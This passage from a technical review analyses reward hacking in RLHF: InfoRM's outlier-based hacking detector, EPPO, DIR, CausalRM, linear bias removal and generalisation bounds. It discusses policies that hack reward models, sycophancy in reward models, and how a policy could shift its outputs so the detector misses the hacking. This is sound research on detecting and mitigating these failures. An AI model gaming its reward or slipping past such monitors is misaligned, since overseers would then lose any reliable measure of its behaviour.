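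The 2025 paper also tested using the MOP to decide when to stop training with an ordinary reward model. With Llama2-7B, the policy stopped early did much better than one trained to the end, and better than one trained with a KL penalty. The test covered AlpacaFarm and the helpfulness prompts but not the harmlessness prompts, where hacking is most persistent. The paper did not compare the MOP with simpler stopping rules, such as a limit on KL divergence or a periodic check of GPT-4's win rate, so the results show that early stopping helps but not that the latent space is needed to decide when to stop.

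### False alarms and missed hacks

Miao and colleagues support the link between outliers and hacking with plots of distances and representations. They do not report what share of hacked responses the test catches or how often it flags normal ones. Without both rates, readers can't tell how many of the alarms would be false. For example, if 5% of responses are hacked, and the test flags 90% of these and 5% of the normal ones, then among 1,000 responses it flags 45 hacked ones and about 48 normal ones.

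A good answer may also be an outlier if the reference policy always answers that type of question badly, and IBL would then penalise the improvement. Such cases cannot have dominated these experiments, because IBL raised the win rates. However, the reference policies were already competent chatbots. A weak reference policy, or much longer training, would be a harder test.

The opposite error is to miss hacking that stays in the normal region. In the two-dimensional example, the MOP counts only responses with D² above 9.2, so a policy could move every response to (1.5, 0) and the MOP would still be zero. If the reward model overvalues the first entry of S, this shift is hacking. A test of that entry's average would easily detect it. With 100 responses, the average has a standard error of 0.1 under the reference policy, so a shift of 1.5 is fifteen standard errors.

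No measure based on S can distinguish two responses with the same representation. If the bottleneck has discarded information about accuracy, a fluent false answer may have the same representation as a true one. A drift towards falsehoods would then be undetectable in the latent space.

Using a detector as a training penalty also makes its low scores poor evidence that hacking has stopped. Most of the hacked responses came from policies trained with ordinary reward models, and those policies had no incentive to stay close to the reference responses in InfoRM's latent space. IBL adds that incentive, so a low MOP is partly a direct result of the penalty. GPT-4's labels and win rates, which also improved with IBL, are better evidence.

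### Whether detection needs a bottleneck

Miao and colleagues claim that the outlier pattern is unique to InfoRM. In a plot of an ordinary reward model's representations, the responses are more scattered, and some outliers are not cases of reward hacking. They attribute the difference to the bottleneck, which they believe produces a compact space organised by preference.

The evidence for this is thin. It consists of t-SNE plots, which do not preserve large distances reliably. The compressed representation also has only 128 entries, while the ordinary one has thousands. A fairer test would reduce the ordinary representation to 128 entries, compute Mahalanobis distances in both, and compare how well they identify hacked responses. In 2024, Miao and colleagues varied β and the number of entries, and found that hacked responses were outliers at every setting. This counts against the explanation,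 because the pattern should fade as β becomes small if strong compression causes it.

The energy-loss paper finds a signal of hacking in the policy instead of the reward model, without using a bottleneck. A layer's energy loss on a token is the sum of the absolute values of its inputs minus the same sum for its outputs. If the final layer receives (3, −2, 1) and returns (1, −1, 0.5), its energy loss is 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. The energy loss for a response is the average over its tokens. Miao and colleagues found that the final layer's energy loss rose during reinforcement learning in all the models they tested, most of all for responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked. Their method, EPPO, subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the absolute difference between the policy's energy loss and the reference policy's on the same prompt.

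They explain the pattern with a theorem about the mutual information between prompt and response, which they use as a measure of relevance:

I(prompt; response) ≤ average of (ΔE + α)² / (2σ²) + log √(2πσ²)

ΔE is the energy loss, σ is a constant, and α is the layer's average output energy minus its average input energy. So α is minus the average of ΔE, and the average on the right is the variance of the energy loss. Raising the energy loss by the same amount for every prompt leaves the bound unchanged, so the theorem does not show that higher energy loss makes responses less relevant. A second theorem in the paper, which bounds relevance by the size of the final layer's output, fits the observations better because that size does fall during training. But a lower upper bound need not mean lower relevance. More direct evidence comes from a measurement on three models, in which responses with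 excessive energy loss depended less on their prompts.

Both papers compare their penalties with InfoRM on Llama3-8B. The figures are again win and loss percentages:

| Method, against InfoRM alone | Helpful | Harmless | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM with IBL | 25.8–20.8 | 43.6–17.9 | 25.7–21.8 |
| Ordinary reward model with EPPO | 40–21 | 48–20 | 39–25 |
| InfoRM with EPPO | 46–17 | 60–15 | 44–22 |

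These are separate experiments, so small differences mean little. Still, an ordinary reward model with the energy penalty beats InfoRM by more than IBL does on all three sets of prompts. EPPO also reduced the number of outliers in InfoRM's latent space without using that space in training, which is better evidence for the outlier measure than the low MOP under IBL. The two signals seem to respond to some of the same failures, and the energy signal requires no compressed representation. All three papers come from largely the same team and use the same GPT-4 checklist, so the agreement between the signals covers only the kinds of hacking on that list.

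## Removing a named bias by minimising its mutual information with the reward

InfoRM's bottleneck treats all information about a response alike, so Li and colleagues argue that it cannot guarantee the removal of any particular bias. Their method, DIR (Debiasing via Information optimization for Reward Models), requires developers to name a bias first. It then penalises the mutual information between the named attribute and the reward model's representation.

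### Earlier penalties on correlation

Several methods from 2024 and 2025 penalise the Pearson correlation between the reward and an attribute such as length or the use of lists. This correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line.

In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. They found that duplicating or padding a step raised its score even when the content stayed the same. Their training minimises the squared correlation between score and step length, while a second network learns to maximise its output's correlation with length. To get the final score, they subtract both a term based on that output and a fixed amount per token.

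In one test on the MATH500 benchmark, a language model wrote 16 solutions to each problem and the process reward model chose one. CoLD raised accuracy from 44.8% to 49.2% and cut the average length of the chosen solutions from 556 tokens to 313. The fixed penalty per token, used alone, shortened the solutions less and left accuracy at 44.8%. Zheng and colleagues warn that a correlation penalty can also produce useless scores, since random scores are uncorrelated with length too, so they also train on correctness labels.

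Two quantities can be strongly dependent even when their correlation is zero. Suppose answers of 100, 200 and 300 words are equally common and receive rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The correlation between length and reward is zero, but length determines the reward completely, and their mutual information is 0.918 bits. Li and colleagues prefer mutual information because it is zero only when two quantities are independent.

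### How DIR works

DIR aims to maximise

I(prediction; prompt and responses) − λ · I(prediction; b)

where the prediction is the response that the reward model prefers, b is the named attribute and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss takes care of the first term, through the Barber–Agakov bound. The second term needs an upper bound, because training has to push it down.

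The text of the two responses determines b, the network computes its representation H from the text, and the prediction depends only on H. By the data processing inequality,

I(prediction; b) ≤ I(H; b)

Removing the attribute from H therefore removes it from the prediction. This is stricter than necessary, because H could contain information about length that the last layer ignores.

DIR limits I(H;b) with CLUB, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound, which Pengyu Cheng and co-authors published in 2020:

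CLUB = average of log p(b|H) over matched pairs − average of log p(b|H) over mismatched pairs

A matched pair takes H and b from the same comparison, and a mismatched pair takes them from different ones. If H contains no information about b, the two averages are equal and CLUB is zero. Suppose b is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and H predicts it correctly 90% of the time. The true mutual information is 0.53 bits and CLUB is 1.27 bits. The bound is loose, exceeding even the 1 bit of entropy in b, but lowering it to zero would still remove the information.

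The true p(b|H) is unknown, so DIR trains a small network q to predict b from H and uses its probabilities instead. The paper proves the bound only for the true p, so with a poor predictor the result may not be an upper bound. If q always outputs 50%, the estimate is zero however much information H contains about b.

Training therefore alternates between two steps on each batch:

1. The predictor q learns to recover b from the current representations.
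2. The reward model lowers its Bradley–Terry loss plus λ times the CLUB estimate.

The debiasing loss is printed with the wrong sign, which would add information about the bias, but the text makes clear that the loss is meant to remove it. Because the predictor q keeps adapting, the reward model gains little by encoding length in a new way. It could still encode length in a form that q, a two-layer network, cannot detect. Training a larger predictor on the finished representations would test for this, whereas the paper's tests examine the scores.

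Predicting the exact length of a response from H is difficult, so Li and colleagues use differences within each pair. For length, b records only whether the chosen response is longer than the rejected one, and q receives the difference between their vectors. The data processing argument still holds because a linear last layer computes the score gap from this difference. Using the difference instead of joining the vectors raised accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat comparisons from 78.9% to 83.6%, but lowered accuracy on safety by 1.2 points.

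This choice loses some of the generality of mutual information. For example, a reward model that favours medium-length answers will prefer the longer response in some comparisons and the shorter one in others, so b may not reveal the bias.

### Tests on length, flattery and formatting

For the length experiments, Li and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on an open preference dataset from Skywork. On RM-Bench, the ordinary model's scores correlated with response length at 0.533, although the chosen responses in its training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones. DIR had the lowest correlation of the methods compared, at 0.468, but this reduced the share of score variance that length accounts for (r²) only from 28% to 22%. Both correlations pool scores from different prompts, which are not directly comparable, so some of the correlation may not be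 length bias.

They then used the reward models for reinforcement learning. With DIR, the Llama-3.1 policy averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, against 62.8% both with InfoRM and before training. DIR's lead over InfoRM shrinks from 3.4 points to 0.7 without TriviaQA, where DIR scored 55.9% and InfoRM 30.6%. Training on 20,000 general prompts is unlikely to have taught the model so many facts, so the jump may reflect how it phrases its answers. Results from a second policy, which had not gone through RLHF before, are stronger evidence for DIR because its 3.9-point lead there hardly depended on TriviaQA.

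For sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, the team planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." at the start of one response in 20%, 40% or 80% of the training comparisons. In the hardest version, 70% of the planted phrases went to the chosen response. The test then added the phrase to rejected responses. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Training comparisons with the phrase | Ordinary | InfoRM | DIR |
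|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.1 | 86.6 | 85.1 |
| 40% | 82.6 | 87.2 | 88.6 |
| 80% | 79.7 | 84.0 | 86.2 |

The averages over all nine settings, including those where the phrase was neutral or marked rejected responses, are 85.7%, 88.3% and 90.0%. InfoRM achieved about 60% of DIR's improvement without any information about the phrase. The objection that general compression offers no guarantee is correct, but compression helped considerably here.

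A model can also score well on this test without ignoring the phrase. If the phrase appeared mostly in rejected responses during training, a model can gain accuracy by penalising it. In one such setting, DIR scored 93.9% with the phrase in the test and 87.4% without it, whereas a model that ignored the phrase should do equally well on both. Averaged over the nine settings, this gap is 3.5 points for the ordinary model, 3.0 for DIR and 1.7 for InfoRM. The overall scores suggest that the two versions of the test contain different comparisons, so some of the gap may come from a difference in difficulty.

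In the formatting experiment, which did not test InfoRM, about 2% of the training examples falsely labelled a bold or list version of a response as better than a plain one. The ordinary model preferred bold text in 89.0% of comparisons and lists in 92.5%. DIR reduced these figures to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%. Its accuracy was 5.3 points lower than the ordinary model's on one RewardBench category and 6.5 to 8.7 points higher on the other three. Deleting the false examples also removed the bias, but it lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points. That drop is surprisingly large for removing 2% of the data, so random variation between training runs may explain part of these differences in accuracy.

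DIR can penalise several biases at once, using a separate predictor for each. When the phrase appeared in 40% of the training comparisons, penalising sycophancy alone raised accuracy on the altered test from 82.6% to 88.6%. Adding a length penalty lowered it to 84.4%. Both biases were still smaller than in the ordinary model, but each penalty was less effective than on its own.

### Splitting the representation in two

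A developer can only name biases that somebody has noticed. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a reward model that is meant to work without a list of named biases. CausalRM divides the representation into a causal part with 128 entries, meant to capture what makes people prefer a response, and a non-causal part with 512 entries, meant to capture everything else. Both parts are noisy vectors like InfoRM's. The reward is a weighted sum of the causal entries only.

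The training loss has five terms:

- the Bradley–Terry loss, computed from the causal part
- a KL penalty on the causal part, which acts as an information bottleneck
- a KL penalty on the non-causal part
- a reconstruction loss, which is low if the two parts together allow a linear layer to recover the original vector
- an adversarial term, which keeps information about preferences out of the non-causal part

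For the adversarial term, a second linear layer learns to predict the preferred response from the non-causal part. Gradient reversal multiplies the gradient from this layer by −1 before it reaches the rest of the network, which therefore learns to make the prediction fail.

It is not obvious why this should remove a bias. The reward uses only the causal part, so length affects it only by getting into that part, and the adversarial term may push it there. If the longer answer wins three comparisons in four, for example, length helps to predict preferences, so the adversarial term penalises information about length in the non-causal part. The reconstruction loss then favours keeping that information in the causal part, and only the general bottleneck counteracts this. Yang and colleagues prove that the causal factor can be recovered, up to an invertible transformation, but only under certain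 conditions on how the factors vary. They acknowledge that recovering true causes from preference data remains an open problem in general.

The experimental results are nevertheless good. On mathematical problems, the team grouped correct solutions by length and compared the average normalised reward of each group. The standard deviation across groups was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.14 for a single bottleneck, and 0.12 and 0.09 for two methods that explicitly target length.

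In a sycophancy test, 80% of the chosen responses in training and 20% of the rejected ones began with "Sure, here is the response:". This bias lowered accuracy on test comparisons from the same dataset by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM. InfoRM ended at 66.8% accuracy, about the same as the two methods designed to remove a named bias (66.7% and 67.1%).

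InfoRM did much worse when Yang and colleagues used it to train a policy on mathematics. The policy's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 48.0% while its predicted reward diverged upwards, which is reward hacking in the strict sense. Part of the decline is due to formatting, because many solutions broke off early or lacked the boxed final answer that the grader required. CausalRM raised accuracy to 74.0%, and an ordinary reward model raised it to 67.8%.

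The ablations, which remove one component at a time, show changes in accuracy in percentage points. "New" means test sets from outside the training data:

| Removed from CausalRM | Maths | Maths, new | Sycophancy | Sycophancy, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split into two parts | −4.0 | −3.1 | −3.8 | −3.9 |
| Reconstruction | −1.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 | −2.6 |
| Adversarial term | −3.1 | −4.1 | −3.3 | −4.0 |
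| KL penalty on the causal part | −2.8 | −4.5 | −0.5 | −4.1 |
| KL penalty on the non-causal part | −6.1 | −4.0 | −6.7 | −2.2 |
| Both KL penalties | −9.7 | −11.0 | −24.6 | −13.2 |

The first row probably overstates the benefit of the split. Its underlying accuracies are identical to those of the InfoRM baseline, which used a bottleneck weight of 0.1. CausalRM uses 0.001, and Yang and colleagues report that even raising this to 0.01 lowers accuracy. InfoRM may therefore have done badly on mathematics because its standard setting compresses too much for that task. CausalRM also seems to need most of its components, since on mathematics every reduced version except the one without reconstruction was less accurate than an ordinary reward model.

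### The accuracy lost by removing length

In the eight comparisons from the first section, the better answer is also the longer one in six. The table compares a model that judges quality perfectly with the most accurate model whose choices contain no information about length. The last two columns count how often each model picks the first answer:

| Longer answer | Better answer | Comparisons out of 8 | Quality model | Length-independent model |
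|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | first | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| first | second | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| second | first | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| second | second | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The quality model does not use length, but its choices still carry the same 0.189 bits about length as the annotator's labels. Removing this information means picking the first answer equally often whether it is longer or shorter. The most accurate model that does this gets two comparisons wrong, so accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

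The length-independent model makes both of its mistakes when the longer answer is better. It is right in four of those six comparisons, and in both comparisons where the shorter answer is better. Removing all information about length has biased it against long answers.

No training method can avoid this loss. If the model picks the first answer equally often in both groups of comparisons, but that answer is better in 3/4 of one group and 1/4 of the other, the error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 1/2. The same trade-off appears for groups of people in research on fairness in machine learning, where requiring predictions to be independent of group membership, called demographic parity, reduces accuracy whenever the true outcomes differ between groups.

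How much accuracy the reward loses depends on how closely the removed attribute follows quality. Suppose the differences in quality and length between two answers are normally distributed with correlation ρ. A reward that carries no information about length then misranks at least arcsin(ρ)/π of pairs, which is 3% for a correlation of 0.1 and 17% for 0.5.

A weaker requirement, which fairness researchers call equalised odds, avoids the loss in this example. The model's choice must be independent of length once we know which answer is better. The quality model satisfies this requirement and is perfectly accurate.

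DIR's stated objective is the stronger requirement, but its implementation is closer to the weaker one. The implementation always places the chosen response first, and penalising I(H;b) in that format amounts to penalising I(H;b|Y) with the order randomised. A representation that encoded only quality would therefore receive no penalty in the eight comparisons. However, if annotators always chose the longer response, b would never vary in this format, and the penalty would be zero however strongly the reward model favoured length.

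A strong penalty can still reduce accuracy in practice. RM-Bench separates easy comparisons, where the better response is more elaborate, from hard ones, where the worse response is. Raising λ from 1 to 10 increased DIR's accuracy on hard comparisons from 47.9% to 64.4% but lowered it on easy ones from 88.9% to 74.9%. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 69.4% to 70.2%. RM-Bench weights both kinds equally, so elaborate style has little predictive value there and removing its influence loses little accuracy. On RewardBench, Li and colleagues found that accuracy dropped significantly at λ = 10, and they chose λ = 1 for their main experiments.

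### Biases that survive correction

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models, four of them close to the state of the art. Its standard for length, similar to equalised odds, is that length should not change the ranking when correctness stays the same. For grade-school mathematics problems, it compared an incorrect solution of about 184 words with two correct ones, one concise (about 171 words) and one verbose (about 477).

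All five models showed a length bias, but not in the same direction. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, favoured verbose solutions. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, favoured concise solutions and sometimes ranked a concise wrong one above a verbose correct one. The length-independent model makes the same kind of mistake in the eight comparisons, although the newer models' mistakes could also come from the particular data their developers selected.

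Fein and colleagues correct finished reward models without retraining them. They average the internal vectors of verbose solutions and those of concise ones, and take the difference as the direction p for length, scaled to a length of 1. They then remove that direction from each vector h:

h_new = h − α · (p·h) · p

If p = (0.6, 0.8), h = (2, 1) and α = 1, then p·h is 2 and the new vector is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along p. This deletes only one linear direction, which is less than DIR's penalty is meant to remove, but it is much easier to apply.

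The correction narrowed the accuracy gap between concise and verbose solutions. It also worked outside mathematics. On RewardBench 2, it cut the DeBERTa model's rank correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07, while average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The statistical test for this accuracy loss used a five-point margin, so a considerably larger decline would also have passed.

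Reward models also penalise expressions of uncertainty. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of doubt, and all five models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hesitant wrong one. Removing the direction for hesitation reduced both effects.

A related experiment shows how easily a correction can go too far. Fein and colleagues attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which statement the reward model preferred. They then measured how well this preference tracked whether the model could identify the correct answer. The figures are rank correlations, and higher is better:

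| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

At α = 1.5, the formula reverses the component along p instead of removing it, and most of the useful information disappears. The two Llama-based models already lose much of this information at α = 1. A developer would therefore have to tune the correction separately for each model.

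The method did not work for sycophancy. The team selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a user's suggestion to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. This trade-off resembles the one in the eight comparisons, because agreement is a fault on some questions but a sign of a correct answer on others.

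The five reward models also favoured or penalised the writing styles of particular language models. The correlation between reward and style averaged about 0.1 in magnitude but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Fein and colleagues say this bias had not been characterised before and is too entangled with content for a single linear correction. DIR could target it only after someone had defined a measurable attribute for each style.

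## What generalisation bounds say about compressed representations

Miao and colleagues attribute InfoRM's results to better generalisation, arguing that a reward model that discards irrelevant details of its training examples should overfit less. An appendix offers a theorem in support, but the theorem does not hold up. Some other attempts to prove that compression helps a model on new data are sounder, but their results depend on how much the network has learned from its particular training set, which a bottleneck does not penalise.

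### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is a model's average loss on new data minus its average loss on training data. If a reward model misranks 10% of its training comparisons and 27% of new ones, the gap is 17 percentage points. A model with a small gap can still be bad. For example, random scores misrank about half the comparisons in both sets, so their gap is close to zero.

A generalisation bound limits the gap without using new data. Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky published an influential one in 2017, which Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Recognizable Information Bottleneck*, state as

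|average gap| ≤ √(2σ² · I(W;T) / n)

Here T is the training set, n is the number of examples in it, and W is the set of parameters the network learns from it. I(W;T) is in nats, and the average is over possible training sets. The constant σ reflects how widely the loss can vary. For an error rate, where each comparison counts as 0 or 1, σ is ½ and the bound becomes √(I(W;T) / (2n)).

A model can do unusually well on its training set only if its parameters depend on that set. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 finished reward models on 20,000 comparisons and keeps the most accurate. The choice carries at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats of information about the comparisons, so on average the chosen model's accuracy on them overstates its true accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points.

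Training a network involves a much freer choice of parameters. Lyu and colleagues note that I(W;T), the mutual information between the parameters and the training data, can be infinite when the data fully determine the parameters, and that it is notoriously hard to estimate.

### Information in the parameters and information in the representation

The quantity that a bottleneck penalises, I(X;S), can be large when I(W;T) is zero, and small when I(W;T) is enormous.

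A scoring rule written before anyone sees the comparisons has an average generalisation gap of zero, because it contains nothing from the training set. This is true even if the rule keeps a complete copy of each response in S, which makes I(X;S) as large as it can be.

A lookup table, the opposite case, memorises the preferred response in every training comparison and applies an arbitrary fixed rule to all others. Its representation is the resulting choice, so I(X;S) is at most 1 bit. It makes no errors on the training set but errs on about half of new comparisons, a gap of about 50 percentage points. If the training labels are balanced, its bottleneck objective on that set is 1 − β, the highest value any representation can reach.

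Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) report in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* that Hafez-Kolahi and co-authors used a counterexample based on such overfitting against an earlier conjecture. The conjecture bounded the gap by I(X;S) alone, treating the encoder, the part of the network that computes S, as if it were independent of the training data.

### The theorem in InfoRM's appendix

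The theorem that Miao and colleagues print has this form:

average gap ≤ η^(L/2) · √((2σ²/n) · log I(X;S)) ≤ η^(L/2) · √((2σ²/n) · log |S|)

L is the number of layers that lose information, η is a constant below 1, and |S| is the number of values the representation can take. They cite Zhang, Zhang and Tao (2022) for the proof. That paper, *Information-Theoretic Odometry Learning*, is about estimating a camera's movement from images and motion sensors, and two of its three authors also worked on InfoRM.

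InfoRM's appendix has log I(X;S) where the original theorem has I(X;S). This is presumably a copying error, since a logarithm appears only in a corollary of the theorem, where log |S| replaces I(X;S). The extra logarithm makes the formula meaningless whenever I(X;S) is below 1 nat, because the quantity under the square root is then negative. InfoRM can easily reach such values, since the earlier limit of 1.9 bits per comparison with noisy labels is only 0.66 nats per response.

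The second inequality gives an infinite bound for InfoRM, because InfoRM draws S from a continuous normal distribution, which makes |S| infinite. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues have a further corollary that rounds each entry of S to a grid and assumes that no entry exceeds some limit M. Normally distributed entries have no such limit, but one can cut them off at 5. The bound on the error gap for 20,000 comparisons is then 18 points with 128 entries, leaving out the factor η^(L/2), which could only lower it. With 32 entries, the bound is 8 points, but InfoRM worked best with 128, the largest number tested in 2024.

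Correcting these errors does not rescue the theorem, because the original assumes that the network's prediction is a one-to-one function of its input and parameters. In other words, one could work out the exact input from the prediction. Since the network computes its prediction from S, S must also identify the input, and therefore

I(X;S) = H(X)

for every network that meets the assumption. The theorem then allows no compression at all. Its central lemma, I(X;S) ≥ I(X;W), reduces to H(X) ≥ I(X;W), which is true of any two discrete quantities. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can be conservative and leave a looser one to future work. InfoRM's appendix does not mention it.

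The odometry paper also uses X in two senses. The Xu–Raginsky bound depends on information about the whole training set, whereas a bottleneck limits information about one input, and the paper uses X for both. If X is the whole training set, H(X) grows in proportion to n, so the two cancel and more data never improve the paper's bound. If X is a single input, the paper's bound is false. It would limit the lookup table's gap to 0.4 points, when the actual gap is 50. The table is not one-to-one, but appending a copy of the input and the parameters to its output would make it so. With 200-bit inputs, this change would raise the bound only to 5.9 points.

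The Xu–Raginsky bound still holds, and I(X;S) still cannot exceed log |S| when S takes finitely many values, but neither fact shows that penalising I(X;S) narrows the generalisation gap. InfoRM's claim to a theoretical guarantee depends on the theorem, although its experimental results do not.

### A bound that includes the encoder

Kawaguchi and colleagues prove a bound that does apply when the encoder learns from the same data as the rest of the network. With high probability,

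gap ≤ c₁ · √([(I(X;S|Y) + I(encoder;T)) · ln 2 + c₂] / n) + c₃/√n

with information in bits. The first quantity is what S retains about the input beyond the label. The second is what the encoder has absorbed from its training set. If the encoder is fixed in advance, the second disappears and c₁, c₂ and c₃ grow at most logarithmically with n. If it learns from the data, c₃ also grows with the square root of I(encoder;T).

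The proof first considers a fixed encoder. For each label, nearly all inputs produce one of roughly 2^I(X;S|Y) typical representations. If there are few typical representations, the training set contains many examples of each, so the average loss on each is close to its true value. This holds for any decoder, the part of the network that turns S into a prediction. The proof then requires the bound to hold at once for all of the roughly 2^I(encoder;T) encoders that training could plausibly produce. The lookup table no longer contradicts the bound, because the information it has memorised counts in the second term.

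The theorem assumes a bounded loss and finite sets of possible inputs and encoders, which is reasonable on a digital computer. For continuous representations, one can round S to a grid and add to the bound twice the largest change in loss that the rounding causes. A coarser grid lowers the information but raises this added term, so it does not necessarily improve the bound.

Kawaguchi and colleagues also tested whether the quantities in the bound predict the gap. They trained 540 image classifiers on subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with 15,000 training images each. The table gives correlations with the gap in loss, using the smallest value over the network's layers for the first and third measures:

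| Measure | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;S given Y) | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Information about the training set in all parameters | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| I(X;S given Y) + I(encoder;T) | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The combined measure does best, as one might expect from the theorem. However, averaging I(X;S) over the layers gives a rank correlation of 0.85 without any encoder term, so the improvement depends partly on how one summarises the layers.

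A smaller experiment on points in a plane held estimated I(X;S) roughly constant and kept the 180 models that learned the training set adequately. Their accuracy on new points still ranged from 78.8% to 99.6%. The sum of the two information terms had a Pearson correlation of 0.41 with the generalisation gap when the encoder term was rescaled to match the average size of the other term, but only 0.02 without rescaling. The theorem adds the two terms in the same units, so this result only weakly supports the formula, although inaccurate estimates may explain the low correlation.

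Kawaguchi and colleagues also found that the amount of compression predicted the generalisation gap less well when they imposed a bottleneck during training, as InfoRM does. A correlation among networks trained without a bottleneck is therefore a poor guide to what happens when developers impose one.

### The bounds for 20,000 comparisons

The table takes n = 20,000, as in the simulations by Miao and colleagues, and compares InfoRM's limit of about 10 bits per comparison with a representation that retains 1,000 bits. It gives bounds on the error gap in percentage points, and the last two columns contain only the main term from Kawaguchi and colleagues, √([I(X;S|Y) + I(encoder;T)] · ln 2 / n):

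| Bits learned from the training set | Xu–Raginsky | Main term, S retains 10 bits | Main term, S retains 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 18.6 |
| 200 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 20.4 |
| 2,000 | 18.6 | 26.4 | 32.2 |
| 20,000 | 58.9 | 83.3 | 85.3 |

(The first column refers to all parameters for Xu–Raginsky and to the encoder alone for the main term.)

Compression makes a large difference in the first row, where the encoder is fixed, but almost none in the last. Starting from a pretrained language model should reduce how much the encoder needs to learn from the comparisons, but InfoRM still trains the encoder on them, and it can learn a great deal. If random errors flip a quarter of the labels and the reward model fits every label, its parameters must contain at least 16,200 bits about the training set. The Xu–Raginsky bound is then at least 53 points, which is uninformative because random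 guessing is wrong only half the time.

The column for 10 bits is also too favourable to InfoRM. The constant c₂ includes the entropy of any noise that the network adds to S when it scores new responses. Rounded to the nearest tenth, 128 InfoRM entries of almost pure noise have an entropy of about 687 bits. Giving this entropy the same weight as the other terms raises the first figure in the column from 1.9 to 15.5. If InfoRM scores responses without noise, this term disappears, but the 10-bit limit no longer applies, because it holds only for the noisy representation.

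A held-out test set gives a far tighter guarantee than the information bounds. With 2,000 new comparisons, there is at most a 5% chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than 2.7 percentage points, whatever the network has memorised. This is enough to check whether a reward model generalises, though the information bounds might help explain why it does.

### Objections to mutual information

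Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, doubt that I(X;S) is the right quantity at all. Zaidi also co-wrote the 2020 review of the information bottleneck that the first section drew on. They collect four criticisms:

- **The existing bounds are too weak.** One from 2018 includes a term proportional to |S|/√n. If each of 128 entries could take only two values, |S| would be about 3 · 10³⁸.
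- **Geometry seems to matter more.** In experiments that they cite, the gap depended on whether representations gathered in a few clusters, not on I(X;S).
- **Mutual information ignores structure.** It stays the same if a reversible scrambling of S, like the encryption described earlier, tangles a simple boundary between good and bad responses.
- **It can be infinite,** as explained earlier for deterministic networks.

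Sefidgaran and colleagues apply the first criticism to the bound by Kawaguchi and colleagues, and the calculation above supports them on the bound's size. The other criticisms are weaker against this bound. Rounding avoids the problem of infinite information, and scrambling S does not invalidate the bound because it holds for every decoder, though a tangled boundary may be much harder to learn.

The main example is a learner that receives numbers between 0 and 1, each labelled according to whether it exceeds an unknown threshold. The learner picks a threshold that fits the training data. If the true threshold is one half, each prediction carries roughly 1 bit of information about its input, however many examples the learner has seen. A bound that counts the information in each prediction separately therefore never falls below 1.18, although an error gap cannot exceed 1.

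But the predictions cannot vary separately, because a threshold can label 40,000 numbers in only 40,001 ways. Describing all the predictions for 20,000 training examples and 20,000 new ones therefore takes 10.6 nats, and the corresponding bound in the paper, √(2 · 10.6/20,000), is 3.3 percentage points. This is a convincing case against counting the information in each prediction separately, but it does not refute Kawaguchi and colleagues, because the prediction here contains almost no information about the input beyond the label, so I(X;S|Y) is close to zero.

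### Description length as an alternative

For representations, Sefidgaran and colleagues prove that the average gap is at most

2 · √((2 · MDL + K + 2) / n)

K is the number of possible labels, which is 2 for comparisons. MDL, the minimum description length, is the number of nats needed to describe the representations of n training examples and n new ones together, given a reference distribution. That distribution must treat examples with the same label alike, whether or not they were in the training set. If training and new examples produce similar representations, the description can be short. The lookup table needs a long description because its representations match the labels on every training example but only half of the new ones.

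The measure accounts for the encoder's structure, and it stays finite for continuous representations if descriptions can be approximate. It also explains why clusters help, since naming a cluster takes fewer bits than giving an exact position.

A useful guarantee still requires an extremely short description. With 20,000 comparisons, limiting the gap to 10 percentage points allows only 23 nats for all 40,000 representations. InfoRM's penalty, which measures each response against a fixed normal distribution, allows far more. It permits up to 6.9 nats per comparison, so the total could reach 276,000 nats and the bound 10.5, or 1,050 percentage points. The bound does not fall as the number of comparisons grows, because the description lengthens in proportion. Sefidgaran and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed distribution with one that depends on the data, and report that this improved on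 the usual bottleneck in simulations.

Lyu and colleagues also consider the usual bottleneck bounds vacuous, and propose penalising representations that make training examples easy to recognise. They take n pairs of examples and toss a coin to choose which one in each pair to train on. If the representations reveal R nats of information about the coin tosses, the generalisation bound is √(2R/n). Revealing 0.01 bits per pair gives a bound of 0.118, or 11.8 points. R can't exceed n · ln 2, so the bound is always finite, but its worst-case value of 1.18 is useless.

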